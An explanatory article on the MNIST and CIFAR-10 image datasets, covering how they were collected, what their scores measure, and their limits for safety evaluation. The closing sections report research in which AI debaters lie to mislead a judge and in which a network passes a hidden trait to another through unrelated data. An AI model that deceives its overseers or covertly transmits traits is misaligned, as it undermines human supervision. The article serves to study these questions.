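# MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the limits of standard benchmark datasets in safety evaluation

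## What are MNIST and CIFAR-10, and what does a score on them measure?

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are two collections of small labelled images that researchers use to train and compare programs that recognise what a picture shows. MNIST, from the 1990s, contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, from 2009, contains tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both are free to download and come with a fixed division into training and test images, so different research groups can compare results. This makes them benchmarks, which are standard tasks with a standard way of scoring. Much of the research on the robustness and safety of neural networks relies on experiments with one or both of them. How far those experiments apply to systems in real use depends on what a score on these images measures.

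### The two datasets

MNIST stands for Modified NIST, after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which supplied the original scans. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, the collection has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and no writer contributed to both. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels and has a label from 0 to 9. A program receives the image as a list of 784 whole numbers, one per pixel, ranging from 0 (white background) to 255 (black). The creators scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in the frame by its centre of mass, so the program never has to find the digit on a page or separate it from its neighbours.

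CIFAR-10 is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which he, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took from a larger collection. They divided the images into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and each has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

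The classes do not overlap, partly because the creators left some objects out. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. A program trained on CIFAR-10 will still give a picture of a pickup truck one of the ten labels, because it has no other options. The test set contains no pickup trucks, so the score does not measure how the program labels them.

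### How a classifier works and how researchers score it

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. The simplest kind on MNIST is a linear classifier. For each of the ten digits, it multiplies the 784 pixel values by that digit's 784 weights and adds up the products, then returns the digit with the largest total. To train it, a program starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the classifier's answers with the correct labels on the training images and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the errors. A neural network has several layers of such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between them.

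The training images are a poor place to measure success. A program that merely stored all 60,000 training digits with their labels, and looked up the answer each time, would make no errors on them (unless two identical images had different labels) and would have nothing to offer for a digit it had not stored. Researchers therefore hold out a test set: labelled images that play no part in training. They run the finished classifier $f$ on the $n$ test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, compare its answers with the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and report the test error, which is the share of images it got wrong:

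$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

The term in the sum equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Accuracy is one minus the test error. Both datasets have 10,000 test images, so each mistake lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

Test error is a fact about 10,000 particular images. What researchers usually want to know is the probability of a mistake on a fresh image from the same source. They model the source as a distribution $P$, meaning all the image-and-label pairs it could produce, each with its probability, and write the error over the whole distribution as

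$$R_P(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x)\neq y\right].$$

In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) call this quantity the risk, and its counterpart on a finite sample the empirical risk. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because that would require every image the source could produce. The test error is a good estimate of it if the test images are independent draws from $P$ and nobody used them to choose or adjust $f$. The typical size of the sampling error (the standard error) is then about $\sqrt{R_P(1-R_P)/n}$. If a classifier gets 1% of 10,000 test images wrong, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so the risk is probably between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%.

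The distribution $P$ is a theoretical construct. For MNIST, it would be something like "digits written by the kinds of people who wrote these, scanned and centred in the same way", and no one has a list of all such digits to sample from. Hardt and Recht warn that even defining a good population for a problem is often tricky, but they set the difficulty aside for most of their theory, as the field generally does.

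### The best scores in 2026

Error rates on both datasets fell quickly until there was little room left for improvement. In the results table that LeCun and colleagues kept on the MNIST page, a linear classifier gets 12.0% of the test digits wrong. LeNet-5, a 1998 convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position in the image), gets 0.95% wrong, and a committee of 35 convolutional networks from 2012 gets 0.23% wrong. Later records came from similar combinations of networks. *MNIST-NET10* (2020) reviews these combinations and lists the four best at that point as making 21, 19, 17 and 13 errors in 10,000.

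The highest published MNIST score appears to be 99.91%, or nine errors, from An, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*. The score is inflated because the team used test accuracy to select the networks. They trained 30 networks of each of three types and saved each one when its test accuracy peaked. They then combined networks of the same type in threes, kept the ten combinations of each type with the best test accuracy, and joined one combination of each type by majority vote. The 99.91% is the best result among these larger groups. Randomly assembled groups averaged 99.81%, about 19 errors, and these also used networks saved at their peak test accuracy. Single networks averaged about 99.7%.

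The record on CIFAR-10 is 99.612%, set by Bruno, Moroni and Martinelli (2022) in *Efficient Adaptive Ensembling for Image Classification*. The previous best was 99.5%. The new record equals 38.8 errors per 10,000 images, so it is presumably an average over the five random seeds that the team used in the last stage of training. It still ranked first in an April 2026 copy of Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10*, a community leaderboard that is far from complete. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on large image models pretrained without labels, reports similar scores from an entirely different method. It compares nine pretrained models on CIFAR-10. The researchers left each pretrained network unchanged and trained only a single linear layer on its outputs. Eight models scored between 99.3% and 99.6%, and the ninth scored 98.6%.

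These top CIFAR-10 scores all depend on pretraining with large numbers of other images. Networks trained from scratch score lower, and their results show how much harder CIFAR-10 is than MNIST. In *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*, Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network this way on both datasets, including their own FlyVision, a compact design modelled on the fruit fly's visual circuits.

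| Network, trained from scratch | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer network | 97.50% | 52.60% |
| LeNet | 98.60% | 70.87% |
| FlyVision | 99.34% | 78.03% |
| ResNet18 | 99.22% | 83.44% |

The best and worst scores differ by less than two percentage points on MNIST and by more than 30 on CIFAR-10. ResNet18, a standard network with 11.2 million weights, could probably score higher on CIFAR-10 with a different training routine. Krizhevsky lists 11% test error, or 89% accuracy, for a much older network whose training data included altered copies of the images.

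### Saturation

A benchmark on which all the best models score nearly the same no longer helps anyone choose between them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores cluster well below that ceiling, they call this stagnation, since a new kind of model may yet pull ahead. They found nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied to be saturated, but the same calculation works for any accuracy score.

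Their method compares the best score $s_1$ with the fifth best, $s_5$. The gap between them counts as noise if it is smaller than about twice its standard error,

$$s_1-s_5\;\le\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n}+\frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n}}.$$

In the *DINOv3* comparison, the best model scores 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and the fifth best 99.5%. With 10,000 test images, the right-hand side is 0.19 percentage points, so the gap of 0.1 is within the noise. Akhtar and colleagues also define an index, $\exp(-(\Delta/\mathrm{SE})^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap and SE its standard error. The index approaches 1 as the leading scores get closer together. Here it is 0.33 if all 10,000 images count in full, which Akhtar and colleagues would label moderate. It is 0.99, or very high, under their default setting, which replaces the number of test images with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate.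 Comparing two models image by image could also detect smaller differences than this formula can, because both models classify the same 10,000 images.

The other columns of the same table give plainer evidence. The nine models within one percentage point of each other on CIFAR-10 range from 74.1% to 92.0% on a collection of aircraft photographs, so their CIFAR-10 scores barely reflect how much they differ. MNIST reached this state earlier. Hardt and Recht report that researchers widely consider it too easy, since the best models fail only on a few pathological digits.

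Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark was a valid test of a task, a saturated score means the task is solved. For CIFAR-10, the solved task is assigning one of ten labels to small photographs from one particular source.

### From a score to a safety claim

Safety evaluation means gathering evidence on how often a system will fail in use and what harm those failures will cause. "In use" means with the inputs, places, users and circumstances in which its makers intend it to work. Engineers call a written specification of these conditions the operational design domain, and the frequency of each kind of input within it the operational profile. A distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training or test data and what the system encounters in use. The shift may involve new kinds of input or familiar kinds in different proportions.

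Let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs in use, and let $c$ be the harm that follows from a given answer when the truth is $y$. Getting from a benchmark score to a safety claim then takes three inferences, one for each arrow:

$$\hat{R}(f)\;\longrightarrow\;R_P(f)\;\longrightarrow\;R_Q(f)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[c(f(x),y)\right]$$

A machine that reads handwritten postal codes photographs an envelope, splits the five-digit code into single digits, classifies each digit and routes the letter. If its classifier gets 20 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits wrong, its test error is 0.2%.

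The inference from the test images to other images of the same kind is that the classifier would have a similar error rate on new digits from the same sort of writers, prepared in the same way. Given sampling error alone, its true error rate on such digits could be roughly 0.1% to 0.3%. It may be higher than that if the developers picked this classifier out of many because it did well on those 10,000 test digits.

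The next inference is from the test score to error under operating conditions. Real envelopes have smeared ink, coloured paper, digits that touch, and codes half hidden under a postmark, and the step that separates the digits can fail before the classifier receives anything. The mix of easy and hard images also affects the score. LeCun and colleagues note that the first 5,000 MNIST test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. A classifier with 0.1% error on the easier half and 0.3% on the harder half scores 0.2% overall, but its error would be 0.3% in a sorting office where all the handwriting resembled the harder half. A larger test set from the same source, even one with ten times as many digits, would give a more precise estimate of $R_P$ but leave the difference between $R_P$ and $R_Q$ as uncertain as before.

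Test error also doesn't measure how much harm mistakes cause, because it gives every mistake the same weight. If a classifier misreads 0.2% of digits and its errors are independent, about 1% of five-digit postal codes will contain a mistake, which is 1,000 letters a day in an office that handles 100,000. In the United States, the first digit of the code stands for a group of states, so a mistake there can send a letter across the country, while a mistake in the last digit usually sends it to a nearby post office. Most of these letters arrive late with little consequence, but a few contain a court date or a hospital appointment. Test error also leaves out the rest of the sorting system. A machine that passes doubtful digits to a human clerk will misdirect fewer letters than one that always accepts the classifier's answer, even if both use the same classifier.

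## Where did the images come from, and what was left out?

NIST used the digits that later became MNIST in a 1992 contest on reading census forms. The training and test digits came from different groups of people, and a classifier trained on the first group made far more mistakes on the second. MNIST's creators then mixed the two groups. This gave researchers a better tool for comparing learning methods, but it removed the difference that the contest had exposed. CIFAR-10 never had such a difference, because its creators split a single pool of photographs at random.

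### The 1992 census contest

For almost thirty years, staff at the US Census Bureau had heard claims that machines would soon read handwriting. In the late 1980s the Bureau asked NIST to help it check them, and in 1992 the two agencies held an open contest. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that NIST sent 29 groups from North America and Europe a disc with more than 300,000 labelled images of single handwritten digits and letters for training. It later sent a second disc with about 85,000 unlabelled images for testing. Twenty-six groups returned answers from more than 45 systems. Christopher Burges of AT&T Bell Laboratories, later one of the three creators of MNIST, sat on the organising committee.

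The contest covered one step of the census job. A machine that processes a whole form has to identify the form, find each field, cut the field into characters, classify each character and use context to correct the result. NIST did the cutting itself, so contestants only had to classify. About half of the systems had an error rate below 5% on digits. The best, from the company OCR Systems, got 1.56% wrong. A person who classified 10,000 of the same digits, at about two per second, got 1.57% wrong. NIST concluded that machines were approaching human performance on isolated digits, and warned against extending this conclusion to unconstrained handwriting.

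The training digits, Special Database 3 (SD3), predated the contest. As part of the 1990 census, 2,100 of the Census Bureau's 3,400 permanent field workers had filled in and returned a sample form, copying printed characters into boxes. NIST prepared the test digits, Test Data 1 (TD1), for the contest. They came from 500 high-school mathematics and science students, who filled in similar forms as a short exercise in class. Wilkinson and colleagues suspected that the workers who returned a form were unusually motivated. They thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the general public faced with a census form.

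Most contestants remarked that the test digits seemed different from the training digits and harder to recognise. At the suggestion of one of them, NIST measured the difference. It took the digits of 500 writers from each set and divided each 500 into ten blocks of 50 writers. Its classifier reduced every image to 48 numbers that captured the main ways in which digit images vary. It then compared each test digit with all the training digits and chose the class whose examples lay closest overall. For the error within a set, NIST trained on nine blocks and tested on the tenth, until every block had served once as the test. For the error across sets, it trained on 450 writers from one set and tested on every block of the other. These are the average errors, with the standard deviation over the blocks:

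| Training digits (450 writers) | Error on census workers (SD3) | Error on students (TD1) |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers (SD3) | 1.7% ± 0.3 | 6.8% ± 0.4 |
| Students (TD1) | 3.5% ± 0.3 | 3.8% ± 0.5 |

A developer who had only the census workers' digits, and who tested on workers left out of training, would have expected an error of 1.7%. On the students' digits, the error was 6.8%, four times as high. The first figure is a sound estimate of $R_P$, and the second is an estimate of $R_Q$.

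The students' digits were harder for this classifier even with suitable training. When trained on other students' digits, it still got 3.8% wrong, which accounts for 2.1 points of the 5.1-point rise. The remaining 3 points come from training on census workers instead of students. NIST noted that training on students gave nearly the same error on both groups, and inferred that TD1 was more diverse and covered most of what SD3 contained. TD1 was still an imperfect substitute for SD3, because training on census workers gave half the error on other census workers that training on students did.

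One of the missing patterns was the crossed seven, which many Europeans write with a bar through the stem. It was far more common among the students than among the census workers. Eastman Kodak entered two otherwise identical versions of a system, one trained on SD3 alone and the other on SD3 with crossed sevens added. The addition cut the error on the test digits from 4.7% to 4.1%. The German company AEG reran the test after the contest with its own training digits in place of SD3, and its error fell from 3.4% to 2.9%.

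### Writers or software?

NIST attributed the gap partly to its segmenter, the program that cuts handwriting into single characters. It had used an older version on the census workers' forms than on the students'. Five hundred forms have room for about 65,000 digits, and NIST got 53,449 usable digits (82%) from the census forms and 58,646 (90%) from the students' forms. The older segmenter failed mainly on characters that touched or overlapped. If such characters also tend to be hard to read, SD3 looks clean partly because the segmenter left out many of the census workers' worst digits.

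The results for letters gave another reason for doubt. A classifier trained on census workers' capitals had an error rate of 14.2% on census workers and 19.4% on students. One trained on students' capitals had an error rate of 16.5% on students and 19.3% on census workers. Each group was about equally hard for a classifier trained on the other, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that the students wrote less carefully. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that nobody had proven the explanation by writer population.

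The two explanations have much the same consequence for someone who wants to use such a system. A new segmenter changes the images that reach the classifier, just as a new group of writers does, so an error rate measured before the change may not hold after it. NIST and the Census Bureau's only recommendation to potential buyers was to test any system thoroughly on data from their own application "in a realistic setting". Contestants also wanted more realism. Given a choice for the next contest, they overwhelmingly preferred fields from real census forms to artificial fields of random letters.

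People also filtered the digits. In *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training*, Wilkinson, Garris and Geist (1992) report that one laboratory worker spent about six months checking the SD3 images one by one and rejected any that fitted no class. For TD1, a recognition program proposed the labels, and people checked them on screens of up to 1,024 images with the same proposed label. This was much faster but biased the checkers, since a badly written nine can pass as a four on a screen full of fours.

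Some images have no certain label. As an extreme case, the same report shows four scrawls that together can stand for all ten digits, including one that reads as either a four or a nine. The report argues that a test set should keep all but the most absurd ambiguous digits, because real handwriting contains them. It also points out that an error rate on isolated characters means little until someone has measured how well people read the same characters.

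### How MNIST mixed the two groups

LeCun and colleagues wanted to compare learning methods, and NIST's division made that difficult. They argued that sensible conclusions require results that do not depend on which samples serve for training and which for testing. With census workers on one side and students on the other, the results depended on it heavily. Their solution was to put both groups into both sets. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reprint the original two-paragraph recipe and fill in its missing details by matching MNIST images to their NIST sources. The procedure went as follows:

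1. The creators sorted the students' digits by writer. They put the first 250 students into the training set and the other 250 into the test set, which gave each set nearly 30,000 digits.
2. They filled each set up to 60,000 with census workers' digits from SD3. They started at the first image for the training set and at image 35,000 for the test set, so the two sets share no writers.
3. They cropped the NIST images, which were pure black and white and measured 128 by 128 pixels, then scaled each digit to the standard size without changing its proportions and centred it. The scaling produced the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes.
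4. They released only 10,000 of the 60,000 test digits, possibly because the full set was slow to handle on the computers of the time.

MNIST's standard test set contains only 10,000 of the original 60,000 test digits. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them in 2019, partly to find out whether decades of published scores hold on digits that nobody had used to tune a model.

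Steps 1 and 2 removed the shift. About half the digits in each set now come from students and half from census workers, so crossed sevens and hasty writing appear about as often in training as in testing. This was a sound decision for comparing learning methods, because an accident of the split no longer helps or hurts a method's results. But the standard MNIST files do not record who wrote which digit, so repeating NIST's comparison required going back to NIST's own data. The half-and-half mix also doesn't match any real population of writers. It arose because the students had written enough digits to fill roughly half of each set.

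Classifiers also learn details of how the images were prepared. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error in the centring step leaves the average digit half a pixel from the middle of the frame. Classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the MNIST test set. A sorting machine with slightly different centring software could therefore lose accuracy on the same handwriting.

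Yadav and Bottou also traced the writers of the test set. High-school students wrote the first 5,001 images, and just 48 census workers wrote the other 4,999. The MNIST page says that the clean census digits come first, but the matching shows that the students' digits do. The students' digits appear to be a random selection from all 250 test students, or about 20 digits each. The census digits are one unbroken run from the NIST files, with about 104 digits per worker. At that rate, the full test set of 60,000 would have included some 290 census workers. Digits by the same person resemble each other, so a test on 4,999 images from 48 people is less informative than a test on 4,999 images that each came from a different person.

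The census half of the test set is also so clean that, according to Yadav and Bottou, it contributes little to the total test error. A classifier's error rate on the students' digits can therefore be almost double its published error rate. The rate on the students' digits is probably the better guide to how the classifier would perform on the general public's handwriting, if NIST was right that the students shared the public's attitude.

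### How students chose the CIFAR-10 photographs

CIFAR-10 was a by-product of research on learning without labels. In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) trained networks on about two million unlabelled photographs. To test whether this training helped the networks recognise objects, he needed a smaller set with reliable labels.

The photographs came from Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University had assembled over about six months. They used Google, Flickr, Altavista and other search engines to look up every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun, then removed exact duplicates, as well as images with large white areas, which were usually synthetic figures. They shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels, which gave them 80 million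 images under some 79,000 search terms. Each image's only label was the term used to find it, and this was often wrong.

Krizhevsky's team paid students to remove images that did not belong in CIFAR-10's classes. Each student received one class, such as ship, and went through the search results for that word. A single term returned only about 3,000 images, so the students also examined the results for narrower terms such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate". The team paid by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush, and checked every label the students submitted.

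The students had written rules for choosing images. They kept an image only if the class name was a likely answer to the question of what the picture showed. They rejected line drawings and cartoons but could accept nearly photorealistic drawings. The picture had to contain one prominent object of the class, so a photograph of two equally prominent ships did not qualify. Cluttered backgrounds, unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects were welcome, as long as the student would probably have recognised the object without knowing the class in advance. Under the rules, including a wrong image was worse than leaving out a right one.

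This ranking helps make the labels accurate, which a benchmark needs. It also gave students good reason to reject images they were unsure about, so the dataset contains fewer images that people find hard to classify. A camera on a vehicle or at a factory gate captures those images too, and a safety evaluation has to include the mistakes made on them.

Krizhevsky noticed that the left and right halves of the tiny images, the source of CIFAR-10, tend to resemble each other. He attributed this bias to the way people take photographs, with the ground level and the main object in the centre. Pictures from a camera that nobody is aiming are less consistently composed.

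After removing duplicates, including copies that someone had merely saved again in a compressed format, the team had 6,000 images of each class, which it split at random into training and test images. The two therefore differ only by chance, and a classifier never has to cope with a new source of photographs. The equal class sizes fix the operational profile at ten equal parts. If $a_k$ is a classifier's accuracy on class $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of that class among the inputs in use, then

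$$\text{CIFAR-10 accuracy}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}a_k,\qquad \text{accuracy in use}=\sum_{k=1}^{10}q_k\,a_k .$$

The second formula generously assumes that the pictures within each class stay the same. Even so, the two numbers can differ considerably. If a classifier is right on 99% of the images in eight classes but on only 90% of cats and dogs, which Krizhevsky's early classifier often confused, its CIFAR-10 accuracy is 97.2%. In an animal shelter, where every picture shows a cat or a dog, its accuracy would be 90%.

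### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In 2020 the creators of Tiny Images withdrew the collection. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) had reported racist and misogynistic slurs among the collection's categories, with thousands of images filed under them. The slurs came from WordNet, whose nouns the collectors had used as automated search terms. Prabhu and Birhane noted that nobody had ever audited the result, and objected that the people in the photographs had not consented. The creators estimated that 23% of the 79 million images had people in them.

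The creators of Tiny Images apologised and said they would not try to clean the dataset, in a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020). There were too many images, and at 32 by 32 pixels they were often too small for people to recognise, so even inspecting them by hand could not guarantee that every offensive one would be removed. The creators asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that the accuracy of many of the dataset's labels is unclear, since no group of people ever agreed on them, and that an acceptable label can become unacceptable as social norms change.

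CIFAR-10 stayed in use after Tiny Images was retracted. In March 2026 Krizhevsky still offered it for download and described it as a labelled subset of Tiny Images. Its page in the UC Irvine ML Repository mentions the retraction and carries a warning that images from the web may contain sensitive information. There is a case for treating CIFAR-10 differently from the larger collection, because none of its ten classes is a kind of person and people inspected all 60,000 images. Tiny Images' creators considered such inspection hopeless for 80 million. The case is weaker for the sister dataset CIFAR-100, whose classes include baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The photographs in both datasets also came from the same web searches as the rest of Tiny Images, with no more consent.

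The withdrawal also complicates testing, because anyone who wants new photographs from exactly the same source as CIFAR-10 would now have to take them from a collection that its creators have asked everyone to delete.

### What each selection step removed

| Dataset | Selection step | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NIST used sample forms with boxes | Handwriting from real census forms, letters and cheques |
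| MNIST | Field workers chose whether to return the form | The 1,300 workers who did not, who may have written less carefully |
| MNIST | A segmenter cut out single characters | Many digits that touched or overlapped their neighbours |
| MNIST | People checked the labels | Marks that fitted no class, which a machine in use would still have to handle |
| MNIST | The creators cropped, scaled and centred each digit | The digit's size and position, the paper around it and the neighbouring digits |
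| MNIST | The creators mixed students and census workers | The difference between the people in the training set and those in the test set |
| MNIST | The creators cut the test set to 10,000 | 50,000 digits and roughly 240 census workers |
| CIFAR-10 | The collectors used web search engines | Scenes that nobody photographed and put online, and results far down the list |
| CIFAR-10 | The collectors shrank every image | Fine detail, such as lettering and small or distant objects |
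| CIFAR-10 | Krizhevsky's team chose ten classes | Every other kind of object, including pickup trucks |
| CIFAR-10 | Students required one prominent object | Traffic, herds, crowded harbours and empty scenes |
| CIFAR-10 | Students preferred to reject doubtful images | Many pictures that people find hard to identify |
| CIFAR-10 | The team kept 6,000 images per class | The frequency of each kind of object in the world |
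| CIFAR-10 | The team split the images at random | Any systematic difference in time, place or camera between training and test |

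## Why do safety researchers use them, and what can such results show?

Much of what these selection steps removed matters to a working system, yet researchers who develop tests for neural networks still use MNIST and CIFAR-10 more than any other data, mainly because experiments on them cost almost nothing. Such experiments can show that an effect exists, and sometimes how it works. They are much less reliable for predicting which methods will work on larger models, and they can't show how often a system will fail in use.

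### How common the practice is

In *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019) counted 35 papers up to January 2019 that reported experiments on testing machine learning programs. Eleven used MNIST, four used CIFAR images, four used driving data from Udacity, and two used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. Only one paper reported applying its technique to an industrial case.

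*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies of coverage-guided testing, a family of methods that look for inputs that exercise new parts of a network's behaviour. MNIST appeared in 64 of the studies (72%), CIFAR-10 in 48 (54%) and ImageNet in 25 (28%). The most popular network was LeNet, a design from the 1990s, which 50 studies used. Comparing these figures with Sherin and colleagues' count doesn't show that the use of MNIST has grown, because Sherin and colleagues covered the testing of all kinds of machine learning programs, many of which have nothing to do with images. Both reviews leave out most safety research outside software testing.

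*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) used MNIST to study how one network can pass a hidden trait to another. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (Beebe, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) compared newer network designs on a smaller dataset modeled on MNIST.

### Why researchers choose them

Greydanus (2020) points out in *Scaling down Deep Learning* that training a strong MNIST classifier takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute. Training the leading models of 2020 could take months and hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of electricity. Short training runs also let researchers repeat an experiment many times. Kitkana and Arora ran theirs 100 times, and the result ranged from 26% to 76%, so a single run could have badly misled them.

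The computation needed for training can also limit which methods a study covers. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, tested monitors that reject a network's answer when the network seems unsure. They trained 153 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. For ImageNet they used networks that others had already trained, so they could not test one of their three types of monitor, which needs many separately trained copies of the same network.

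Weiss and Tonella justified using MNIST partly by calling it the most popular dataset in machine learning testing, and they took their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from online tutorials. This kind of popularity sustains itself because anyone with a new method has to compare it with older ones, and the older results are on MNIST. Peer reviewers probably reinforce this by asking for results on a benchmark they know, though that is harder to document.

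Comparisons between results on the same dataset are often weaker than they seem. Sherin and colleagues found that in 19 papers the researchers had built and trained their own networks, and that few of these papers described the networks in any detail. If two testing methods find different numbers of errors on MNIST, the difference may come from the networks rather than the methods.

Small datasets also have a good record as a starting point for new methods. Greydanus compares MNIST to the fruit fly in genetics, and lists methods that began as MNIST experiments and were later scaled up. One is Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. Researchers now routinely use it to train language models. In 2024, a newer rule called Muon cut the record time for training a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor. Moonshot AI later used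 a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion weights.

These are real successes, but a list of successes leaves out the methods that did well on MNIST and did not prove useful afterwards. We would need to know how many such methods there were to judge how much weight to give a good MNIST result.

### A debate about six pixels

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy. Language models of the time were too weak to hold such debates, so they tested the idea with a game on MNIST:

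1. Two players see a test digit, but the judge does not.
2. One player has to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both name their digit before play starts.
3. The players take turns revealing one inked pixel of the image, until the judge has seen six.
4. The judge chooses whichever of the two named digits fits the six pixels better.

The judge was a small network, copied from a tutorial and trained to recognise digits from six random inked pixels. It got 59.4% of digits right when the pixels were random, and the honest player won on 88.9% of the test images when the players chose the pixels. With four pixels instead of six, these figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

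Although the judge in the debate chose between two digits instead of ten, the correct digit still had to beat all nine alternatives, much as it does in ordinary classification. The liar could try each wrong digit in a separate game, and won the image if any of them succeeded.

When the players did not have to name their digits in advance, the liar could change its claim during play, and the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This matches the theory behind debate, in which a liar who commits to one claim has fewer ways to avoid refutation.

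Some of the result is specific to the game. Successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. An honest player could have refuted that lie by pointing to blank paper where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed only inked pixels. The players were also search programs rather than trained systems. They chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment measured near-perfect play. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that it remained open whether training would produce such players and whether human judges would respond in the same way.

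Later experiments with text gave mixed results. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a 2022 study found that debate did not help judges answer questions about stories, while a 2023 study found that it did, using questions from the same collection. The 2023 study had longer debates, and its judges could ask questions but could not read any of the story. The 2024 paper's experiments, with language models trained to win debates, also found that debate improved judges' accuracy.

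*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a worse problem that the pixel game could not have revealed. In earlier human debates, mainly about physics, a dishonest debater could give a long argument with many parts. Both debaters knew that the argument was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. On MNIST, the whole argument consists of six pixels, all with true values. The game correctly showed that debate can help a weak judge, but it left out this difficulty, which makes many real arguments hard to judge.

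### How a network learned digits from noise

Developers often train a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They prompted a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A copy of the model, trained on those numbers, then named owls as its favourite animal more often. They called this subliminal learning and built a small version on MNIST to help explain it.

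Kitkana and Arora repeated the MNIST version. Their network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher learns to classify digits in the usual way, using only the ten digit outputs. The student then trains on 60,000 images of random noise and learns only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs, so it never sees a digit and nothing corrects its digit outputs.

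Chance accuracy on MNIST is about 10%. Over 100 runs, the students correctly classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits, with a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points.

The explanation lies in the weights that all 13 outputs share. Let $L_{\text{copy}}$ measure how badly the student matches the three meaningless outputs, and $L_{\text{digit}}$ how badly it classifies digits. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which a change of weights raises a loss fastest, so a plain training step of size $\alpha$ moves the weights by $-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{copy}}$. For small steps, the effect on the digits is about

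$$\Delta L_{\text{digit}}\approx-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{digit}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{copy}}.$$

If the two gradients point even slightly the same way, their dot product is positive and the student gets better at digits without any training on them. Cloud and colleagues had derived this for a single step from the shared starting weights. Kitkana and Arora checked whether it continues as the student moves away from those weights. The dot product was positive in 78% of steps, although the average cosine between the gradients was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. This slight alignment was enough to improve the student because it persisted over roughly 300 steps.

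To test whether the bias caused the learning, they removed it. Whenever the gradients agreed, they subtracted the part of the copying gradient that pointed along the digit gradient:

$$\tilde g_{\text{copy}}=g_{\text{copy}}-\frac{g_{\text{copy}}\cdot g_{\text{digit}}}{\lVert g_{\text{digit}}\rVert^{2}}\,g_{\text{digit}}.$$

The students still learned to match the three outputs about as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. This is strong evidence about the cause, and such a clean result would be hard to get in a large model.

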